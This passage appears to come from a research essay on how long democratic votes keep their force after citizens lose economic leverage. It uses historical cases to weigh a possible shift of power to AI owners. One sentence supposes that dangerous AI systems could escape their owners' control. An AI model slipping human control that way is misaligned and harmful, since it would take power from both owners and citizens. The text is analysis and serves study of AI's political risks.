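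Schooling and property survived better than votes did. By 1888 the South had 15,000 Black schoolteachers. Frieden and colleagues found that in the early twentieth century, Black people still owned more farms and homes and held better-paid jobs where federal enforcement had been stronger. The gains were smaller in cotton country, where the planters were strongest. These are correlations, but they suggest that a group should turn political power into education and assets while it has the chance.

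Unlike the public as a whole, Black southerners were a minority, about a third of the South's population and a much smaller share of the country's. White voters elsewhere could abandon them without losing any rights of their own. In Weingast's model of resistance, a ruler can safely rob one group as long as the other does not resist. A ruler who wanted to ignore nearly everyone would find it harder to divide people this way, though not necessarily impossible.

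### The end of mass armies

Supporters of wider suffrage in late nineteenth-century Sweden used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". If governments extended rights because they needed soldiers, those rights should have become less secure once armies needed fewer soldiers.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They attributed the rise of mass armies mainly to railways, which could carry and supply large forces. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, with its ideal of the citizen-soldier, was a turning point. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made huge armies less desirable. The United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces in 1945 and has about 1.3 million now.

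Countries did not restrict voting rights as their armies shrank. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and six years later Parliament lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France phased out conscription around the turn of the century, and neither narrowed the franchise as a result. This would be expected if military service had never been the main reason for the vote, and Przeworski found no link between the size of a country's army and the extension of the franchise.

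Taxes on the rich are a harder test. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass wars led to high taxes on the rich, because people thought it unfair to conscript men and leave wealth alone. These taxes fell after conscription ended. The top rate of US income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1973 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain's top rate on earnings fell from 83 per cent in 1978 to 40 per cent in 1988.

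However, countries that still had conscription made similar cuts. Sweden reduced its top rate to about 50 per cent in 1991, nineteen years before it suspended conscription, and Germany cut its rate from 56 to 42 per cent between 1989 and 2005, while it was still drafting young men. Competition for mobile capital, or a change in economic opinion, would explain the cuts in both groups. Public spending on pensions, health and other benefits has also grown as a share of the economy in most rich countries since 1980, so redistribution as a whole did not clearly weaken.

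Citizens lost some leverage over war. Young Americans could resist the draft during the Vietnam War, which made the war politically harder to continue. The United States later fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with volunteers. But modern armies still recruit from the population, and a government may need large numbers of soldiers again. Sweden decided in 2017 to bring back conscription, seven years after suspending it.

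### Oil money and taxpayers

A government that sells oil may be able to spend heavily while taxing its people little. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because it lives on rent from a natural resource. According to rentier state theory, rulers use the money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less ability to insist on one. Some writers on AI compare an economy that no longer needs most people's work to an oil state.

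Many studies had found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of these studies covered too few years and did not compare each country with its own past. They made that comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil made a country less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

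*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Data from 1800 onwards mostly cover years when oil revenue could not have made rulers independent, since no country produced much oil before 1918.

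Andersen and Ross also argue that following oil countries alone cannot show how oil affected them. If oil countries gained 10 points on a democracy scale while other countries gained 30 in the same years, a researcher who looked only at the oil countries would see progress and miss the 20 points that oil may have kept them from gaining. In fact, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with at least $100 of oil income per person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500.

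The size of the effect depends on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove that government takeovers of the industry caused the change. Still, their comparison with countries that had no oil addresses the main weakness in Haber and Menaldo's method, so an effect on dictatorships after 1980 is more likely than not.

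The two sides are much closer on countries that were already democracies. Andersen and Ross cite other research that finds no average effect of oil on these countries, though oil could still have had opposite effects in different ones. An early draft of the rival study, Haber and Menaldo (2008), likewise found no link between oil dependence and the undermining of democracy. Oil money seems to have helped rulers who already governed without elections much more than it helped elected rulers escape elections.

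Norway is the best-known success. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, decades before drillers found the first large oilfield in 1969. The state took most of the profits and since 1996 has put money into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments are supposed to spend only the fund's expected real return. Norwegians still pay about two-fifths of the country's output in taxes, and most adults work. The government therefore still needs its citizens' work and taxes, partly because those citizens had full control of the state when they decided how to use the oil money.

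Venezuela had oil before it had a lasting democracy. Elected governments held office from 1958, when military rule was common elsewhere in South America, and oil money helped rival parties share power peacefully. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, living standards dropped and voters turned against the old parties. In 1998 they elected Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup.

In December 2002 managers and workers at the state oil company joined a strike to force Chávez out, and production collapsed. The government dismissed about 18,000 employees, restored much of the output with the remaining staff and new recruits, and survived. Rising oil prices then paid for popular social programmes. Chávez kept winning elections as he gained control of the courts and much of the media. In 2015, under his successor Nicolás Maduro, the opposition won a large majority in parliament. The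 supreme court blocked most of parliament's decisions, and in 2017 the government set up a rival assembly.

The strike's failure fits the rentier theory well, because a fairly small workforce could keep the government's income flowing. The theory fits less well with the rest of Venezuela's history, since democracy lasted through the 1970s oil boom and ran into trouble when oil income fell. Chávez also came to power with the support of millions of voters and relied on it for years. Norway and Venezuela differed in wealth, in their civil services and in how long they had been democratic, so comparing them cannot show how much oil mattered.

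### Pensioners

Pensioners seem to show that people can keep political power without working. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Governments pay attention to older voters. Since 2011 Britain has promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent, and it has broken the promise only once, after the pandemic distorted the earnings figures.

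This rule lets pensions grow faster than wages. If wages rise by 1 per cent and prices by 2 per cent in one year, the pension rises by 2.5 per cent. If wages rise by 4 per cent and prices by 2 per cent the next year, the pension rises by 4 per cent. Over the two years the pension grows by 6.6 per cent and wages by 5 per cent, so pensioners, who no longer sell their labour, have secured a larger percentage increase than workers.

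The usual reply is that pensioners still have more than their votes to rely on. Most older people in Britain own their homes, and many have savings. Younger workers also have reasons to defend pensions, because they expect to retire and many have retired parents. The state still depends on employees, soldiers and officials, so a government that wanted to stop pensioners from voting would need officials to remove their own parents from the register.

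Greek pensioners kept their votes after the financial crisis of 2010, but those votes could not protect their incomes. Their government depended on loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded spending cuts and did not need the pensioners' votes. Governments of both left and right cut pensions repeatedly. In July 2015, 61 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but about a week later the government accepted similar ones.

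Retired people have voted at high rates for decades. This is still useful evidence on a narrower point, because it makes it unlikely that voters lose interest in politics, or the respect of politicians, once they stop contributing to production. If citizens without work lost political power, apathy would probably not be the reason.

### What each group lost and kept

The next table compares these groups by what they lost and what still supported their votes.

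| Group | What it lost | What still supported its vote | Years of effective voting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men in the US South | Protection by the army (1877) | Needed labour, some Republican support | About 5 to 25 |
| British citizens | Their role in a mass army (1963) | Work, taxes | At least 63 |
| Norwegians | The state's full reliance on their taxes (1970s) | Work, most taxes, control of the oil fund | At least 50 |
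| Venezuelans | The state's reliance on their taxes (before 1958) | Competing parties, an army that accepted elections | About 40 to 60, counted from 1958 |
| British pensioners | Their own work | Savings, younger relatives, a state that needs workers | At least 60, as a group |

Sharecroppers, whose labour was needed most, had the shortest lag. They had lost protection against violence, and they faced armed opponents who wanted to stop them voting and could gain control of the local courts and police. In the cases with longer lags, no opponent had both the motive and the means to take the vote away, even though some of the voters contributed much less to the economy. Rome's citizens also lost their power when generals took control of the armies. Physical force may therefore matter more than economic usefulness in the short run, although usefulness can help to decide who controls the force.

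We cannot infer from the long lags what would happen if citizens lost every support at once. Elections might stay effective as long as rulers need at least one of three things from the public, such as its work, its taxes or its soldiers. A country could then stop needing soldiers, and later most taxes, without visible harm to its democracy, but lose that democracy soon after it stopped needing workers. Alternatively, each support might add some protection, so that democracy weakens a little with every loss. Britain and Norway fit either description, because their economies still need their people's work, as the economy of every rich democracy has so far.

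## Whether past delays say anything about a transfer of power to AI owners

If AI came to do most of the work people do now, much of workers' income would go instead to the owners of AI systems and of the chips, robots and power stations they depend on. Several writers argue that political power would shift to these owners too. Their argument has three premises: democracy depends on citizens having leverage, AI could remove that leverage, and democratic institutions decay without it. Past delays between losing economic power and losing political power bear mainly on the third premise, because someone could accept the first two and still not know how long the decay would take.

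### The case that votes would lose their force

States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. Pessimists take this as a sign that democracy needs unusual conditions. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on those conditions and found three reasons rulers might have chosen to share power. Growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor made the rich less afraid of how the poor would vote, governments needed willing soldiers, and employers needed educated workers. He gives less weight to fear of revolt, which Acemoglu and Robinson stress, partly because countries where many people own guns are no more likely to be democracies. This is weak evidence against their theory, because the theory concerns people who can organize, whether or not they are armed.

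Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay in the 2025 series *The Intelligence Curse*. They suggest that states came to treat people better because of Enlightenment ideas, greater wealth and the state's need for productive citizens. AI would increase wealth and have an uncertain effect on the ideas, but it would remove that need. The history of suffrage only partly supports this explanation for better treatment, since women often gained the vote because parties wanted their support.

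Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people influence institutions both deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, and without trying, because institutions can't run without their labour and cooperation. No society has ever been without the second kind of influence, so it is easy to overlook, and nobody can test the first premise directly.

Kulveit and colleagues support the second premise by examining taxes, the security forces and the law. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive. One that uses machines for policing doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order or side with a crowd. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need other AI systems to explain their rights.

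The loss of tax revenue could be very large. Taxes on employment brought in about 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the whole economy:

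(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 1 and workers get 60 per cent of income, roughly their long-run share in the United States, the most the government can raise by taxing work is 37.5 per cent of the economy. If workers get 6 per cent, the maximum falls to a little under 6 per cent. The government could tax capital instead, but it would then depend on the owners of capital.

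Some jobs may survive because people want a human to do them. Dorrell reports the economist Daniel Susskind's view that we might prefer human teachers and feel a moral duty to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but that a state with no use for educated workers would have no reason to pay for schools. They assume that the parents' votes no longer count, which the third premise is supposed to establish.

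On that premise, pessimists argue that ignoring citizens would become both more profitable and less risky. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop in which inequality gives the rich more influence, which they use to block policies that would reduce inequality. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on it even though it no longer needs them. Competition between countries adds to the pressure to replace people, because a government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

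None of this shows how fast democracy would decline. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine admit that institutions have "lots of inertia" but think that incentives prevail in the long run. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron, which took centuries. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, while iron was common enough to arm many men, and power spread. People who accept all three premises have put the decline of democracy anywhere from a few years after such AI becomes widely available to several centuries from now.

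These writers also disagree about what would replace democracy. Drago and Laine expect a pull towards "entrenched authoritarianism", and von Knebel thinks dictatorships could replace democracies, either gradually or suddenly. Bell and Korinek describe a society in which ordinary citizens have a weaker voice. Kulveit and colleagues consider totalitarianism possible, but in their milder scenario people still vote while politicians follow the advice of AI systems that nobody can properly check. Democratic institutions would then keep their form but lose their power, as republican institutions did in Rome under the emperors, and there might be no identifiable date on which democracy ended.

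Living standards would not settle the matter either, because people can become much better off without gaining the power to remove their ruler, as Omanis did. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had rulers who had been in power since the 1970s. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, report that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. They attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt.

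### What voters would still control

Citizens without work could still change the law, and AI owners would need the law as much as anyone. Shareholders own their company's data centres because courts and police enforce their title, and in a democracy voters choose the government that commands the police. Full automation would also weaken one of the usual defences of business owners, that the business would fail without their skill. If machines did everything, the owners' work would be as dispensable as anyone else's, and only property law would separate them from people who owned nothing.

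AI might also make formal authority more effective. Officials often delay or quietly ignore what parliaments decide. AI systems that reliably carried out the law would give a parliamentary majority more control over the government, and they could help the state find anyone building a private army.

Voters can also act while the economy still needs their work, before the law is their only source of power. Dorrell gives two examples of unions doing this. American dockworkers, who went on strike in 2024, won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they wanted. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after nearly five months on strike in 2023. A national majority could do far more than either union, since it could tax AI companies or take a stake in them.

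Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries. He counts 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person and none in a country above $10,000. He also expects elections to restore the balance after a shock, because if AI harms enough voters, they will replace a government that does nothing with one that tries something else. He expects this only if the shock is not "too abrupt or large" and politicians still answer to the public. The pessimists deny that either condition would hold.

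Hungary's decline also makes the income threshold less reassuring than it was in 2021. Boix considers whether high incomes protected democracy only because they came with greater equality. In response, he cites research in which economic development cancelled the danger from inequality, apparently because very rich people mind higher taxes less. But Rau and Stokes found that even rich democracies were at risk if they were unequal.

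Boix expects AI to make wealth easier to move between countries, which should make its owners less afraid of democracy because voters could take less from them. But that would also make each vote worth less. Irwin and colleagues propose a way round this, a "token tax" charged as a percentage of what customers pay to use AI models (tokens are the small units of text that language models process). The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the company kept its computers. The tax would depend on the firms that run those computers to report usage honestly. It would also raise much less in countries that could not afford much AI, and Boix is more pessimistic about democracy in poor countries for similar reasons.

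Drago and Laine concede that established democracies have handled resource wealth well. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader who replied to *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also found it implausible that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous. If AI systems did become dangerous, their owners might lose control of them too, and the history of one human group taking power from another would be little help.

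The argument from law is the best reply to the pessimists, but it holds only if the people who control force accept the law. Perfectly obedient machines would not have settled the dispute between Venezuela's parliament and its supreme court after 2015, because someone would have had to tell them which one to obey.

### Five differences from earlier cases

AI could reduce the need for people's work much faster than cheap grain reduced the value of English land. A faster change should shorten the lag, as it does in the coup model when the cost of a coup falls faster. It might also provoke an earlier response, because millions of people who lost their jobs in the same year would know that the others had too. Slow harm can go unanswered for a long time. Irwin and colleagues recall "Engel's Pause" in Britain, when real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly,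 and most factory workers could not vote until decades after it ended. But a slow change might not harm workers at all. Dorrell describes a model by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough.

The declining group would also be a majority. Unlike Prussian landowners, who had money but few votes of their own, citizens without work would have the votes but lack money. A majority is harder to disenfranchise openly than a minority such as Black southerners, so it would probably take longer before anyone dared to abolish elections. But elections would probably stop giving the majority what it wants sooner, because large groups find it harder than small ones to organize against lobbying. Owners could also divide the majority by paying some of its members well, such as those who live near data centres or work for the state.

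Automated police and armies would shorten the lag more than any other factor discussed here, since control of armed force decided the outcome in both Rome and the American South. A ruler who wants to cancel an election now needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose each person who knows of the plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If the plan needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

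Surveillance would also help such a ruler. Boix notes that dictators usually know little about who really supports them, and that repression takes fewer resources and provokes less anger when it targets only active opponents. China already had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. However, Von Knebel mentions forecasts that armed drones will become widely available outside governments, which might make rulers wary of the public again but would also arm terrorists. A coup might also become harder than it is today if engineers built military AI to refuse unlawful orders and no single person could change its instructions.

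AI owners could also spend more on politics than the rivals of declining groups did in the past. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of contributions to federal election campaigns until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. In the 1980s they gave about as much as the trade unions, and by 2012 four times as much. Money doesn't always win elections, and rival owners may want different laws. An electricity company, for example, might welcome a tax on AI profits if it reduced the company's own tax bill. Still, higher spending should shorten the lag unless AI becomes so cheap that almost anyone can own an automated business, which Boix thinks possible.

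Democratic habits and law are the clearest reason to expect a longer lag. Prussian landowners were defending a privilege that many Prussians thought unfair, whereas most people in a democracy think everyone should have a vote. Judges, officers and civil servants have spent their careers obeying elected governments. Old democracies break down less often than new ones, though habit may not be the reason. Any protection habit gives seems to weaken once a democracy starts to decline. Von Knebel cites research showing that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown.

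### How long would be long enough

The lag would be long enough to matter if votes kept their force until citizens had passed a protective measure that was hard to undo. Cash benefits would not qualify, because a government that stopped caring about voters could cut them. Broad ownership of capital is a better candidate because it would give people an income and some control over companies after their labour had lost its value. Boix suggests a "universal basic capital", a fixed sum that each person receives at birth and that a tax on robots could fund. Recipients could spend only the returns, and only as adults.

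Shares are legal rights too, and a ruler with an obedient army could seize them. But seizing citizens' shares would weaken the property law that also protects the largest owners, so some rich and powerful people would have a reason to side with the citizens. Cutting a welfare payment would not give them that reason.

Building up that much capital takes time. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country has been paying into it since 1996. An economy growing rapidly with AI might build a fund that size faster, so the two cases below assume ten years. They also assume that labour's importance falls at a steady rate, and that voters and parties recognize the problem once labour has lost a fifth of its importance. Elections come every four years, so the average wait for the next one is two years. The new government then takes two years to pass a law and set up the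 fund.

| | Labour loses its importance in 5 years | Labour loses its importance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Elections during the loss | 1 or 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Voters recognize the problem | Year 1 | Year 6 |
| Next election | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Law in force | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| Labour's remaining importance at that point | None | Two-thirds |
| Fund complete | Year 15 | Year 20 |
| Labour's remaining importance at that point | None | One-third |

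In the thirty-year case, citizens would not need a retention lag, because the economy would still need some of their work when the fund was complete. This would hold even if the first government broke its promise and voters had to wait four more years to replace it. The fund would then be complete in year 24, when labour would still have a fifth of its original importance.

In the five-year case, votes would have to keep their force for ten years after labour had lost all its importance, or for fourteen if the first attempt failed. Past lags have been both longer and shorter than this. The House of Lords kept its veto for a little over thirty years after farm rents fell, but Black southerners kept effective votes for only 5 to 25 years after the army stopped protecting them, even though their labour was still in demand.

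The timetable also shows why it matters when governments act. Boix would introduce universal basic capital only if AI had already cut the number of jobs and created a permanently unemployed class. Irwin and colleagues want taxes on AI in place before governments lose their reason to pass them. Waiting would do little harm in the thirty-year case. In the five-year case, a law would have to take effect five years before labour began to lose importance for the fund to be complete by the time that importance was gone. Voters might not support it that early, when few of them had lost anything, but the owners would also be less rich and less able to stop it.

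A lag that lasted ten years in the past may not last ten years in an age of AI, depending on what caused it. If landowners kept power only until their money ran out, growing poor six times as fast would shorten a thirty-year lag to five years. By contrast, Treisman's estimate that income takes ten to twenty years to affect democracy seems to reflect how long countries wait for a dictator to die or lose power. Faster economic change would not make dictators age faster, so a lag of that kind might last as many years as before.

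In a democracy, though, ten years would include two or three elections, and any of them could bring in a government willing and able to ignore the voters. If the chance of this were one in ten at each election, there would be a 73 per cent chance of getting through three elections without such a government. Nobody knows the real chance, and it would probably rise as voters lost leverage.

Generational change could similarly lengthen the lag. An army officer who learned at twenty to obey elected governments may serve for thirty years. If elections survive because of such people, elections could outlast a five-year economic collapse by decades. But this protection would disappear as soon as a government replaced the officers with machines, possibly long before they were due to retire.

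The evidence available in late 2026 does not show which case is more realistic. Irwin and colleagues cite research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI lost ground while experienced workers did not. An August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. Because this gap is limited to young workers in some occupations, it is still far short of the one-fifth loss at which voters in both cases recognize the problem. Companies have been adopting and building AI quickly. According to a White House report that Irwin and colleagues describe, investment in AI added 1.3 per cent to US output in the first half of 2025, and estimates of its eventual effect on world output range from 1 to 45 per cent. Forecasts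 of when AI might replace most workers also vary widely. Von Knebel thinks large-scale automation particularly likely within five to ten years, while Boix said in 2021 that nobody knew when even a partial version would arrive.
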